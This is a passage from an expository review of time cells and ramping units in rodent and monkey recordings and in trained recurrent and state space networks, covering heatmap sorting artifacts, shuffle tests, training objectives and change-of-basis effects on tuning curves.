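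*Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* (Akhlaghpour, Wiskerke and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings of 105 neurons in nine rats. Each rat pressed a lever, waited 1, 5 or 10 seconds, and then had to choose the lever it had not pressed. The heatmaps for all three delays list the neurons in order of their peak times on the 10-second trials. The diagonal band also appeared on the shorter trials, and peak times on the 5-second and 10-second trials were strongly correlated.

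They then shifted each neuron's spikes by a random amount relative to the task events and repeated the analysis. The 10-second panel of the shifted data must still contain a band, because the neurons are sorted by their peaks in that panel. The panels for the shorter delays are the informative ones. In them, the sequence vanished and the correlation between peak times was no longer significant (p = 0.29). The 5-second trials were held-out data because they were not used for sorting.

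Akhlaghpour and colleagues also calculated a ridge-to-background ratio for the whole population, following a 2012 study by Harvey, Coen and Tank. The ridge was each neuron's average firing in a 1.1-second window around its peak. The background was its average firing in all other time bins, from 50 seconds before the start of the delay to 50 seconds after. Noise inflates this ratio because, unlike the single-cell version, it doesn't use separate trials to locate the peak. In the digit example, with only the peak step as the ridge, the ratio is 28/19, or about 1.5, for the first half and 0.7 for the second. The ratio therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that noise inflates in the same way. Across 1,000 random shifts of the data, the shifted ratio almost never matched the real one at any of the three delays (p < 0.001).

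A significant ratio still doesn't establish a sequence. Because the background window is so wide, neurons that fired steadily throughout the delay and little at other times would also raise the ratio, even though none of them marked a particular moment.

Sorting is riskiest on a single trial, where the noise in each neuron's activity has not been averaged out. In *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory*, Busch, Roussy and colleagues (2024) sorted neurons within individual trials while monkeys remembered a location in a virtual arena and steered toward it. They concede that sorting can create sequences in random data, but report that shuffled data lacked the bands they saw. They also measured how much each neuron's peak time varied between trials with the same target. Peak times were more consistent than in shuffled data, but much less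 consistent than a sharp diagonal suggests. The standard deviation was below 1.5 seconds for 65 percent of 3,543 neurons, which is only modestly regular, since a peak placed at random in a trial of six to seven seconds would have a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2 seconds. The average standard deviation was typically about 270 milliseconds smaller than in shuffled data on correct trials, and about 70 milliseconds smaller on incorrect trials.

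### Where the peaks fall

The distribution of peak times is informative because sorting does not affect it. Peaks spread evenly over the delay form a straight band, while a surplus of early peaks makes the band curve. Akhlaghpour and colleagues found more early peaks in the striatum than in their shifted data. In the hippocampus, Cao and colleagues estimated that the chance of finding a time cell with its peak at time t falls roughly as 1/t. They modeled this chance as t raised to the power −α, where α = 0 would mean an even spread, and estimated α at 0.92 (95 percent interval 0.73 to 1.11).

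Coverage of the delay is a weaker measure. Lu and colleagues score their networks by the fraction of time steps at which at least one active unit peaks. The peaks need not be narrow or occur for any particular reason. Their model has 50 units. If these peaked at random over a 30-step delay, they would cover about 82 percent of the steps on average. The network used for their main results scored 45 percent. A high score can therefore result from scattered peaks alone.

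### One order for every condition

The order of the units should stay the same across conditions if their sequence marks time in general, and should change if it also depends on what the animal is remembering. Readers can see which is true only if every heatmap panel uses the same row order.

Shahbaba and colleagues ordered their neurons by the peaks during one odor and kept that order for the others. The band weakened, which showed that the timing depended partly on the odor. *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* ordered 1,083 prefrontal neurons by their average over four conditions and used that order for all four panels, which looked very similar. However, each condition contributed a quarter of the average that set the order, so noise alone would have left a faint band in every panel.

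Lin and colleagues kept units in the same order across some of their network heatmaps. In the duration task, they set the order using correct trials, and the pattern was much the same on incorrect trials. In the memory task, they set it using trials with the left stimulus, and the units peaked in a different order after the right stimulus. Sorting the left and right trials separately would have produced a neat band in each heatmap and hidden this difference.

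Several of Lu and colleagues' heatmaps have this problem. In a lap-counting task, their network received a repeating input and had to register the end of each lap. They sorted the units separately within each of four laps and concluded that the sequence reliably re-emerged in each one. But the panels cannot show whether a unit that peaked early in the first lap also did so in the second, and they would look much the same if every unit had changed places. Lu and colleagues also re-sorted the units when they lengthened the delay, but in that case they state explicitly that units did not keep their relative positions.

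The appearance of a sorted heatmap also depends on which units are included and how they are grouped. Lu and colleagues grouped units by how often they oscillated, then sorted each group by peak time, which puts the slow units in a band above the fast ones. In one comparison, they removed the fast units to make the picture clearer.

Re-sorting is defensible if another test addresses consistency. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports sorting neurons separately for each group of trials, but also correlating firing patterns between odd and even trials and between groups. It also reports a sequentiality index, which is high when peak times are spread evenly and only a few neurons are active at any moment. The requirement that few neurons be active at once penalizes populations of broad curves, which a coverage score does not.

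### Ramps at the ends of the band

A falling ramp peaks at the start of the delay, and a rising ramp peaks at the end. Sorting by peak time therefore puts ramping units at the top and bottom of the heatmap, where they look like the beginning and end of the sequence. Most units in Lu and colleagues' trained network counted as ramping, so a heatmap of the whole population would consist largely of rows that peak at or near the start or end of the delay.

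Ramping units can also mimic finer features of time cell sequences. Lin and colleagues point out that their heatmaps, like those of animals, have more peaks early in the delay and wider fields toward the end. Units whose activity falls during the delay would add to the early peaks, and units whose activity rises would look like wide late fields. The heatmap alone cannot show how much of either effect would remain without the ramping units.

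Noise can also make peaks pile up at the edges, because an edge value has a neighbor on only one side. Smoothed random curves therefore peak at the first and last steps more often than at those in the middle. In the second half of the digit example, every peak falls on step 1, 7 or 8. Researchers can reduce both problems by plotting ramping units separately and by searching for peaks before and after the delay as well as during it. Akhlaghpour and colleagues searched from one second before the delay to one second after it, so a neuron still rising when the delay ended could peak after it.

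### Steps that average into ramps

Trial averaging can create a shape that no single trial has. For example, a unit might be silent when a ten-second delay begins, then jump to full activity at a random moment and stay there, with every moment equally likely. After three seconds it has jumped on 30 percent of trials, and after seven seconds on 70 percent. Its average activity rises in a straight line from zero to full, so it would pass the test for a ramp almost perfectly.

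In the lateral intraparietal area, part of the monkey parietal cortex, average activity ramps up while the animal judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether activity in single trials also ramps up or instead jumps in a sudden step. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that neurons that step individually can still produce a ramp in the population's activity.

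Single trials are difficult to classify as ramps or steps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports an attempt to do so with fluorescence signals recorded as animals chose when to move. A ramp was the better fit for about half the trials and a step for the other half, although other analyses in the study favored slow ramps.

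Recording many neurons at once can help because it gives more information about each trial. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes recordings from the lateral intraparietal area and the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives its output. The two areas had similar average activity, but their activity on single trials followed different processes. In the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, models of single-trial activity predicted spike times better than the trial average did, according to *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*.

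Averaging also broadens peaks. If a cell's field shifts from trial to trial, the variance of the averaged field is approximately the variance within a trial plus the variance of the shifts. Cao and colleagues estimated the two separately for their 131 time cells. The shifts had a median standard deviation of 0.69 seconds, and in 93 cells they were larger than the width of the field itself. With shifts of that median size, a field with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds would have one of about 0.85 seconds in the average. Averaging probably causes some of the widening of late fields in published heatmaps, but not all of it, because within single trials the width still grew by about 0.14 seconds for each second of delay.

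This problem is less likely in networks, because with identical input and no noise a unit's step must happen at the same moment on every trial. Researchers can also check individual trials, and Lin and colleagues plot 100 of them alongside the averages of their example units. The problem returns when trials differ, as in Lin and colleagues' spatial version of the memory task, where the simulated animal could move around an arena during the delay. A unit that switched on whenever the animal reached a certain spot would do so at different times on different trials, and its average could look like a ramp.

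## Which training tasks produce time-cell-like units

Hidden units pass the tests for time cells so easily that counting the ones that pass in a single network reveals little. Researchers learn more by comparing networks that have the same structure, go through the same tests and differ only in their training task, because any consistent difference in tuning must then come from the training. Lin and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with 50 networks per task.

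### Two tasks, one architecture

Each network passed its input through 128 LSTM units and then a layer of 128 ordinary units. It output a policy, which is the probability of taking each available action, and a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. In this estimate, a reward counts for 99 percent as much with each step of delay. The value is used only during training, when actions that bring more reward than the estimate become more likely.

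Time-cell-like units and ramping units appeared in networks trained on both the duration task and the memory task. The number of time-cell-like units was similar across the two tasks, but most networks trained on the duration task had more ramping units, and therefore more units with both labels. The tasks also seemed to lead to different solutions. Networks trained on the duration task easily learned the memory task afterward, but whether networks trained on the memory task could then learn the duration task depended heavily on their random starting weights. Lin and colleagues concluded that ramping units can help with timing but also occur when a task doesn't require it.

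The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the two conditions differed in more than whether the task required timing. Lin and colleagues recorded the duration networks during the stimuli as well as the delay, and a network receives constant input while a stimulus is on. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for the duration task. When they stopped resetting the hidden state to zero between trials in the memory task, the number of ramping units fell and some units oscillated instead. The number of ramping units therefore depends partly on a training detail unrelated to timing.

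However, units can clearly develop peaks without timing demands. The delay between the two stimuli of the duration task always lasts 20 steps, and the network does not need to measure it, yet units peaked throughout it. *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022), an earlier version by the same group with 512 LSTM units and four networks, had reported the same result. In that version, elapsed time could be decoded perfectly from the units' activity at each step of the delay. Its heatmap of the delay leaves out units that peaked at the beginning or end, which removes many possible ramps.

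### Separating value from action choice

Lin and colleagues suspected that the value output was responsible for the tuning in the memory task. The choice in that task does not depend on the length of the delay, but the value does. With 40 steps to go, a reward is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, of what it will be worth at the end. A correct value estimate must therefore rise by about half during the delay, in an almost straight line, and the network cannot produce that rise unless something inside it changes with time. (The methods section of the paper defines the sum of rewards over past steps, which would leave the value flat until the reward arrived. The rest of the paper describes value as an estimate of future reward, which is the usual definition.)

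To test the idea, they built networks with two separate pathways that received the same input, each with its own 128 LSTM units. One pathway produced only the value and the other only the policy. Single-peaked and ramping units appeared in the value pathway as before, while units in the policy pathway oscillated during the delay and almost none ramped.

The pathways also differed in what they retained about the stimulus. Lin and colleagues correlated each unit's tuning curve on left-stimulus trials with its curve on right-stimulus trials. In the value pathway, the correlation was close to 1 for almost every unit, so the activity did not depend on the stimulus. In the policy pathway, it was negative for most units, so a unit's activity tended to be high after one stimulus at times when it was low after the other.

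Both results make sense given what each output requires. The value pathway has to track how soon the reward will arrive, but it can ignore the stimulus because a correct choice earns the same reward whichever stimulus came first. The policy pathway has to remember the stimulus, but it does not need to track time because the two options appear automatically when the delay ends.

This is the best evidence that a particular objective shapes temporal tuning, but it has two weaknesses. First, many of the two-pathway networks never learned the task, so the result comes from the subset that did. Lin and colleagues think the others failed because the policy normally benefits from the effect of value training on the shared units. Second, some oscillating units in the policy pathway also passed the test for time cells. The pathways differed in whether ramps appeared and in the shape of the curves,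 but they did not divide cleanly into units that passed and units that failed. The figure's title, that these units only emerge when a network calculates value, is therefore too strong if "time cell" means a unit that passes the test.

### Removing the memory demand and adding space

In another version of the memory task, the correct choice was always left, so the network did not need to remember anything. It learned this version much faster, and time-cell-like and ramping units still appeared. These units responded almost identically after the left and right stimuli, whereas in the original task their tuning curves for the two stimuli were mostly negatively correlated.

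Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the stimulus from the activity of all the units at a single time step. It succeeded throughout the delay in the original task, but its accuracy gradually fell to chance in the no-memory version. The units fired in sequence in both versions, so the memory demand affected only whether the sequence carried the stimulus. Animal experiments disagree on whether such sequences require a memory demand. In the 2008 wheel experiment, rats with nothing to remember rarely showed such firing, but Salz and colleagues later found time cell sequences in rats on a looping task without a memory load.

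The no-memory version still had a 40-step delay with a reward at the end, so the network had to estimate a rising value. The result is therefore evidence that memory does not cause the tuning, and it is consistent with value causing it.

In the spatial version, a simulated animal moved around a triangular arena, and the network received an overhead image of the arena as input. This network had 256 LSTM units and extra image-processing layers. A correct choice earned 100 points and nearly every other action lost 5, which favored the shortest route. Units again had reliable temporal tuning. Some also responded to particular locations in a way that depended on the remembered stimulus, as "splitter cells" in the rat hippocampus do.

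Lin and colleagues then measured how much information the units carried about stimulus, time and location together, and repeated the calculation after replacing each of the three in turn with random values. The information dropped significantly when they randomized location (p = 0.00001), but not when they randomized time (p = 0.117) or stimulus (p = 0.144). In the version without movement, randomizing either time or stimulus had reduced the information significantly.

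Temporal tuning may reflect other variables that change along with time, though the spatial result supports this only in a limited sense. An animal that takes the shortest route is usually in the same place at the same moment of each trial, so location can stand in for time. A small drop after randomizing time means that time added little to what location already provided, but elapsed time could still be readable from the units.

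### Networks trained to produce a specified output

Supervised learning is an alternative to reinforcement learning in which the researcher specifies the correct output at every moment and training reduces the network's error. These networks receive no reward and estimate no value, so researchers can use them to test whether temporal tuning depends on either.

In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2020) trained recurrent networks of 256 units on four timing tasks. In the interval production task, two pulses arrived 600 to 1,200 milliseconds apart. After a variable delay and a "go" signal, the network had to respond once the same interval had passed again. In the other three tasks, the network had to compare two intervals, or give the right answer about a location or a stimulus's strength at the right time. Bi and Zhou sorted the units by peak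 time, without classifying individual units with a shuffle test, and found sequences in every stage of all four tasks.

These sequences cannot be attributed entirely to the timing tasks. Bi and Zhou initialized each unit with a strong connection to itself and random connections to the others, because this arrangement was already known to produce sequences like those in recordings. They also describe units whose activity increased or decreased steadily with the length of the remembered interval. These are not ramping units, because their activity varies with the interval across trials rather than with elapsed time within a trial.

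In the production stage, the same sequence ran more slowly when the network had to produce a longer interval. Lin and colleagues' units each kept the same preferred moment whatever the length of the current stimulus. The two findings are compatible, because a network cannot adjust its speed to a stimulus whose length it does not yet know. Bi and Zhou's units also followed a single fixed course while the interval to be remembered was still unfolding. When their network compared two intervals, its speed during the second depended on the length of the first. Lin and colleagues' analysis would hide such an effect because it grouped trials by the length of the current stimulus.

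Bi and Zhou then asked why time has such a strong influence on neurons in tasks that do not require timing. In some monkey experiments, it explains more than 75 percent of the variance in activity during a delay. They measured this share in their networks by averaging activity over all stimuli at each moment and dividing the variance that remained by the total variance. It was larger when the task required timing, but even then it was below the 75 percent found in monkeys. Four changes increased the share in tasks without a timing demand:

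- making the correct answer depend on more of the trial, such as a second stimulus after the delay
- making the input neurons respond more similarly to different stimuli
- training the same network on a timing task as well
- using a fixed delay, so that the network could anticipate its end

The second change shows a limitation of the measure. Suppose time and stimulus each contribute a variance of 3, so that time accounts for 50 percent of the total. If the stimuli become more alike and their contribution drops to 1, time accounts for 75 percent, although the units' temporal tuning has not changed. The fourth change is more relevant to time cells, because most experiments on them use a fixed delay, which an animal can learn.

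*Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* (Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano, 2022) reports on networks of 200 units, 80 percent of them excitatory, that had to produce an output that started rising halfway through an interval of 3 or 6 seconds. Relatively few units ramped, and most of the activity looked like a sequence of peaks. The need for a rising value estimate therefore does not by itself explain the ramping units in Lin and colleagues' networks.

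The experiment also shows that the form of the input affects the units' sequence. In one version, a continuous signal indicated which interval to produce, and in the other, one of two brief signals did so at the start. Twenty networks learned each version, and both versions required the same output. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units by when they peaked in one interval, then plotted the other interval in the same order. The order stayed the same and the sequence stretched in networks given the continuous signal, but the order largely changed in those given brief signals. Sorting a heatmap separately for each interval would have made the two versions look similar. When tested with an intermediate signal, networks trained on the continuous signal produced intermediate intervals, while those trained on brief signals mostly produced one of the two intervals they had learned.

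Networks trained on the same task can develop different tuning. Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained networks of 100 units to report a decision after a learned delay, with no signal to mark its end. The training penalized any output before the response was due. Some networks solved the task with oscillating activity and others with ramping or decaying activity, and they performed about equally well. The amount of training can also matter. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes a small network that first learned to delay its response by drifting slowly toward a resting state, then switched to a repeating cycle with further training.

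Researchers have also compared time cells with units in networks built for practical tasks. *SpikingGamma* (2026) reports that after training on a speech dataset, the units in one layer responded to a single input spike one after another, with later responses lasting longer, much like rat time cells. The evidence is a sorted heatmap shown next to a published plot of the rat data. The network has built-in adjustable delays, so the sequence may come more from its design than from its training.

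### Networks trained to predict their input

Another group of models learns to predict or fill in sensory input. Yu, Wang and Balasubramanian (2026), in *When and Where*, built a recurrent network of 512 units to model CA3, a part of the hippocampus with many connections among its own neurons. The network received 100 input channels, all noisy and some blanked out, and had to reconstruct the complete, noise-free input.

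In the time task, brief events occurred 2.5 and 17.5 seconds into a 20-second trial. The network received partial input for the first three seconds and none after that, so it had to produce the second event at the right time on its own. After training, some units responded to the events and others peaked one after another between them. Yu and colleagues tested for time cells by sorting the units by peak time and correlating peak time with peak width, measured as how long activity stayed above half of the unit's range. The correlation was 0.89, so later peaks tended to be wider, as in animals.

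This is a weaker test than Lin and colleagues' criteria. Yu and colleagues describe no shuffle test, and a mixture of fast decays and steady upward ramps would also give a positive correlation, even if no unit peaked in the middle. The training also included a small penalty on each unit's average activity. This discourages sustained responses more than brief ones, so it could have encouraged narrow peaks independently of any demand for prediction.

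The study's strength is that the same network can be given different inputs. When a simulated animal ran around a circular track and the input reflected only its surroundings, units developed place fields. Sorting them by peak time still produced a sequence, but the later peaks were not systematically wider. In another version, the network received input during the first lap and had to predict the second lap's input. Units active in the second lap had increasingly wide peaks, like time cells, but also kept some of their tuning to location.

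Yu and colleagues then gave the network mixtures of spatial and timed channels, always 100 in total. As they replaced spatial channels with timed ones, the number of place-like units fell quickly at first, then stayed at around 50 until nearly all the channels were timed. The number then approached zero, and widening peaks became prominent. The researchers suggest that spatial channels dominate because they are active almost all the time, while timed channels are active only during events. A unit's label can therefore depend on the input, even when the network and its objective stay the same.

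Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, first trained a network of 380 LSTM units to predict the wall colors that a simulated animal would see next in a T-shaped maze. They then trained it to find a reward, whose side depended on an earlier tone, while still predicting the colors. Units developed place fields, and many responded to the tone or the choice. They did not test for time cells, and such a test would have been hard to interpret because the animal followed a set route, so its location was again correlated with time.

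The table compares the main studies. Their results depend on the tests used as well as the training objectives, and only Lin and colleagues applied a shuffle test to individual units' temporal tuning.

| Study | Network | Training objective | Test for temporal tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 128 LSTM units | earn reward and estimate value | temporal information, line fit, shuffles | peaks and ramps, but oscillations in a separate policy pathway |
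| Bi and Zhou | 256 recurrent units | specified output, with or without timing | sorting, share of variance | sequences, stronger time signal if the task needs timing |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 recurrent units | rising output at one of two times | sorting by each interval, similarity index | mostly sequences, few ramps |
| Jarne and colleagues | 100 recurrent units | decision after a learned delay | activity traces, no time cell test | oscillations, or ramps and decays |
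| Yu and colleagues | 512 recurrent units | reconstruct missing input | sorting, peak width against peak time | sequences or place fields, depending on the input |
| Jude and Hennig | 380 LSTM units | predict input, then earn reward | none | place fields, responses to tone and choice |

### Value, prediction or memory load

Memory load is the weakest of the three explanations for why temporal tuning appears. Lin and colleagues found time-cell-like units in the no-memory version and in the delay of the duration task, where they argue the network does not need to track time. Memory load does help explain why sequences differ between stimuli.

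Value estimation explains the difference between the two pathways, but it is not necessary for sequences. Bi and Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all found sequences in networks that never received a reward. The results don't depend on LSTMs either, since Lu and colleagues found similar units in 2025 in state space models trained with reinforcement learning. It remains plausible that value estimation is one of several objectives that reliably produce peaks and ramps.

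Prediction covers more of the evidence, partly because it is broader. A value estimate is itself a prediction of reward, and a network that anticipates the end of a fixed delay is predicting an event. Hsu and Marzen (2022), in *Time cells might be optimized for predictive capacity*, compared prediction with other objectives mathematically, without training a network. Their model neurons keep a fading record of the input x:

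f(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−st′) x(t − t′) dt′

Here s is the rate at which a neuron forgets, and t′ is how far back the input lies. Hsu and Marzen asked which values of s would be best for each goal. For input that fluctuates like natural video, reconstructing the past pushed s toward zero, so the neurons would hardly forget. Reducing the overlap between neurons pushed at least one rate toward infinity. Only predicting the future gave rates close to those seen in experiments.

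The result assumes that natural video has no strong oscillations and that other neurons supply the current input. Despite the paper's title, its model neurons behave like temporal context cells, and their activity does not peak in the middle of a delay. The calculation therefore supports prediction as an explanation for the range of timescales, but only indirectly as an explanation for time cells.

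Changing whether the delay is predictable would separate these explanations better than adding another task. If an ongoing delay had the same probability of ending at every step, the expected time until the reward would stay constant, and so would the value. Ramps that came from estimating value or anticipating the end should then disappear, while tuning that came from the network's own dynamics should remain. Bi and Zhou partly tested this by comparing fixed and variable delays. The time signal was weaker with variable delays, which supports anticipation as one cause but not the only one.

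Separating value from other kinds of prediction would also require an event that is predictable but has no bearing on reward. Recent animal evidence does not separate them. In *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing*, Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2025) trained mice to compare two odors, the first of which also indicated whether the delay would last 2.5 or 5 seconds. The mice learned the length of the delay even though they did not need it to choose correctly. When a long delay followed the odor that normally preceded a short one, their accuracy fell from 86.5 to 80.8 percent.

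Hippocampal neurons also reflected the expectation. Among neurons that peaked in the first 3.5 seconds of a trial, 11.2 percent of those in the short-delay sequence peaked in the last half-second before the second odor was due, compared with 2.0 percent of those in the long-delay sequence. This matches the effect of anticipation in Bi and Zhou's networks. The sequences also differed between odors, as they did in Lin and colleagues' task with a memory demand. But the second odor also gave the mouse a chance to earn a reward, so either anticipating the odor or estimating value could explain the extra activity.

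## How different mechanisms produce the same peaks and ramps

Networks develop peaks and ramps whether they learn from reward, from a specified output or from prediction. The mechanism that produces them can differ between networks, and between networks and brains. One such mechanism is easiest to see in a state space model, because each unit follows a rule simple enough to work out by hand.

### Rotation in a state space model

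In the three-stimulus task of Lu and colleagues, each stimulus lasted 10 to 50 steps, with 30-step delays between stimuli. A correct final choice earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and comparing the first two stimuli was worth another 5 points. Ten trained SSM networks chose correctly 88.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Ramping units were more common than time-cell-like units (61.8 percent against 21.0 percent).

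During a delay the input is zero, and each unit follows its own rule:

h(t+1) = λ h(t)

Here h is the unit's value and λ is a constant specific to that unit. Both are complex numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane, with the real part as the horizontal position and the imaginary part as the vertical position. Multiplying h by λ turns its point around the origin by a fixed angle and changes its distance from the origin by a fixed factor. Lu and colleagues report that the network learns values of λ that keep this distance constant, so the point moves around a circle at a steady speed. They treat the real part as the unit's activity, which therefore rises and falls in a regular wave.

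Suppose a unit makes half a turn during the 30-step delay, or 6 degrees per step. If x runs from 0 at the start of the delay to 1 at the end, the unit's activity is

cos(πx + φ)

where φ is the angle at which the unit starts. If φ is 0, the activity is cos(πx), which falls from 1 to −1. Its correlation with time is −0.99, so the unit counts as ramping. If φ is −90 degrees, the activity is sin(πx), which rises from 0 to a peak midway through the delay and returns to 0. Its correlation with time is zero, and the unit counts as time-cell-like. Both units have the same λ and differ only in where they were on the circle when the delay began.

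The table shows other starting angles for the same half turn, for a unit that responds identically on every trial. With identical responses, any curve that fails the ramp test passes the shuffle test for a time-cell-like unit.

| Starting angle | Shape of the curve | Correlation with time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | falls throughout | −0.99 | ramping |
| −45° | peaks a quarter of the way through | −0.91 | ramping |
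| −50° | peaks slightly later | −0.88 | time-cell-like |
| −90° | peaks midway | 0 | time-cell-like |
| −135° | peaks three quarters of the way through | 0.91 | ramping |
| −180° | rises throughout | 0.99 | ramping |
| 90° | dips midway | 0 | time-cell-like |

A unit shifted about 47 degrees from a pure ramp loses the ramp label. A unit that peaks a quarter of the way through the delay can therefore still count as ramping, but a slightly larger shift would change its label. The line-fitting step can also leave a consistent residual, so some of the ramping units in the table could qualify for both labels.

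A unit's rotation speed also affects whether it counts as ramping. If starting angles were spread evenly around the circle, 52 percent of units that make a half turn would count as ramping, compared with 74 percent of units that make a quarter turn. A unit that makes a full turn never counts, because its correlation with time is at most 0.78. Slow rotation may therefore be one reason that ramping units outnumber time-cell-like units in Lu and colleagues' network. The rotation speeds in that network come mostly from its starting weights (HiPPO initialization), which training barely changes.

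The distance from the origin may shrink during the rotation. One set of starting weights that Lu and colleagues tested makes the slowest-rotating unit lose 39 percent of its amplitude in each half turn. The labels hardly change, since a fading unit that starts at 0 degrees still has a correlation of −0.99 with time.

The starting angle also depends on what happened before the delay. While a constant stimulus is on, every step adds the same input to the rotating value, and the accumulated value turns at half the unit's own speed. For the half-turn unit, each extra step of the first stimulus therefore advances the starting angle by 3 degrees. If this unit peaks midway through the delay after a 10-step stimulus, its activity would fall steadily through the delay after a 40-step stimulus. Averaging over trials with different stimulus lengths mixes these curves and gives the unit a single label.

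Lu and colleagues suggest that time cells and ramping cells may also be different phases of one rotating process, not separate types of cell. The arithmetic shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of unit in a network. Whether neural activity rotates in this way is an open question, and Lu and colleagues say their model does not prove that evolution produced an equivalent system.

### The same network on different axes

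Plotting the real part is a convention. The imaginary part of the unit that starts at 0 degrees is sin(πx), which peaks midway, so plotting imaginary parts would swap the labels of the ramping unit and the time-cell-like unit.

This is a case of a more general freedom in linear models. A linear model with hidden state h, input x and output y has the form

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t+1)

y(t) = C h(t)

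where the matrices A, B and C hold the recurrent, input and readout weights. Now take any invertible matrix T and replace the hidden state with a mixture of its units, Th. If A becomes TAT⁻¹, B becomes TB and C becomes CT⁻¹, every T⁻¹ meets a T and cancels. The new network gives exactly the same output as the old one for every input, but all its tuning curves may be different. Voelker and Eliasmith, in *Improving Spiking Dynamical Networks*, put it this way: a state space model is unique only up to a change of basis, meaning a change of axes.

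Two units are enough to show the effect. Let one unit's activity be cos(πx) and the other's sin(πx), so that the network has one ramping unit and one time-cell-like unit. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

(cos πx + sin πx) / √2  and  (sin πx − cos πx) / √2

The first unit's activity peaks a quarter of the way through the delay and has a correlation of −0.91 with time. The second unit's activity peaks three quarters of the way through and has a correlation of 0.91. Both units now count as ramping, and the network has no time-cell-like unit left. Turning the axes changed the input and readout weights but not the recurrent weights, because it does not affect a rotation.

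Some properties stay the same when the axes change. The most important are the eigenvalues of A, which describe how particular patterns of activity grow, decay or rotate at each step. In Lu and colleagues' model, the eigenvalues are the λ values of the units. A real eigenvalue between 0 and 1 means that a pattern decays, and a complex pair means that it rotates. Since TAT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A, the rates of decay and speeds of rotation don't depend on the axes, but the percentage of units that ramp partly does.

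Hsu and Marzen point out that a linear network whose units connect only to themselves can do as much as one whose units also connect to one another, but that this is not true of nonlinear networks. The self-connections generally need to be complex numbers, as in the SSM, because the state of a real-valued unit that connects only to itself cannot rotate smoothly.

Voelker and Eliasmith built a model of time cells by choosing the axes its neurons responded to. They designed a linear system of six numbers that stores a sliding window of recent input, then simulated 300 spiking neurons, each responding to one of 300 evenly scattered directions in the six-dimensional space. After a one-second pulse, the neurons fired one after another over 4.784 seconds, the length of the delay in an experiment on the prefrontal cortex of rodents.

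Among the 250 simulated neurons that fired almost only during the delay, later peaks were wider. The correlation between peak time and width was 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the recorded time cells. Width grew by 0.40 seconds per second of delay in the model and by 0.18 in the animals, so the model matches the animals only qualitatively. The simulation also shows that a long sequence of peaks doesn't require an independent timer for each cell, since all 250 neurons used the same six numbers.

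### When the axes have a meaning

Researchers can't freely change axes when the network does something to each unit separately that it doesn't do to mixtures of units, most commonly applying a nonlinear function. An LSTM, for example, applies tanh to each unit's value, and tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b), so mixing the units generally changes the output. Researchers can still reorder an LSTM's units or flip a unit's sign, but the shape of each tuning curve is otherwise fixed.

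The freedom to replace units with mixtures of them can partly return if the nonlinearity has little effect. A tanh unit that stays between −0.1 and 0.1 differs from a linear one by at most about 0.3 percent. If most units stay in that range during the delay, mixtures of them can perform nearly the same computation, so there is little reason to favor the original units.

Keeping the units separate does not fully determine the axes. Lu and colleagues' units do not influence one another during a delay, so a change of axes that mixes units would break that design. But the design still allows turning one complex unit by a fixed angle, because the unit would keep the same λ and the input and readout weights could compensate. That turn could change a ramp into a peak.

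A threshold on the real part removes this remaining freedom. In Lu and colleagues' model, a unit spikes when its real part crosses a set threshold, and the layers that estimate value and choose actions receive only these spikes. The real part peaks early in the delay for a unit that starts at 0 degrees and midway for one that starts at −90 degrees. The readout can weight a unit's spikes but cannot move them in time. The phase therefore affects what the rest of the network receives, which gives the tuning curve a meaning it would lack in a purely linear model.

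The published curves show each unit's real part, not its spikes. A unit whose real part swings between −0.2 and 0.2 would look like any other peak or ramp after range scaling, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would never spike. Plotting each unit's spikes next to its curve would show which parts of the pattern the readout can use.

Neurons have fixed axes for a similar reason. Each neuron turns its own input into spikes, and other neurons receive most of its signals as spikes. A comparison between a neuron's tuning curve and a hidden unit's is therefore easier to interpret when the unit also has its own threshold or other nonlinearity.

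### Peaks made from decaying traces

A neuron's activity can peak without rotation. Suppose two neurons start firing at the same rate after an event, and their activity then decays with time constants of 2 and 4 seconds. A third neuron receives excitation from the slow one and equally strong inhibition from the fast one. At first the two inputs cancel. The fast input then decays sooner, so the difference grows until about 2.8 seconds, when the slow neuron is at half its starting activity and the fast one is at a quarter. The difference then shrinks toward zero, so the third neuron's activity has a single peak even though both of its inputs only decay.

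*Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (Howard, 2022) describes a theory of memory that uses many such traces. Each unit in the first population has its own decay rate s, and its activity τ seconds after a brief event is e^(−sτ). The population's activity is therefore a Laplace transform of the recent past, which rewrites a function of time as a function of decay rates. The transform is reversible in principle, so the population as a whole keeps the information about when things happened.

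A second population approximately reverses the transform by comparing units with neighboring decay rates. Its units follow

s^(k+1) τ^k e^(−sτ)

apart from a constant. The whole number k determines how sharp the peaks are. Each curve starts at zero, rises, and peaks at τ = k/s. With k = 2, a unit tied to a decay rate of 0.5 per second peaks after four seconds. In this account, temporal context cells are the first population and time cells are the second.

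The formula predicts that changing s stretches or compresses the curve without altering its shape, so later peaks are wider in proportion to their time. If the decay rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so are the peaks, and the number of cells falls as 1/τ. Cao and colleagues found both patterns in rat hippocampal neurons. Howard derives the logarithmic spacing by arguing that cells evenly spaced in time would be inefficient, since they would carry increasingly redundant information about the distant past.

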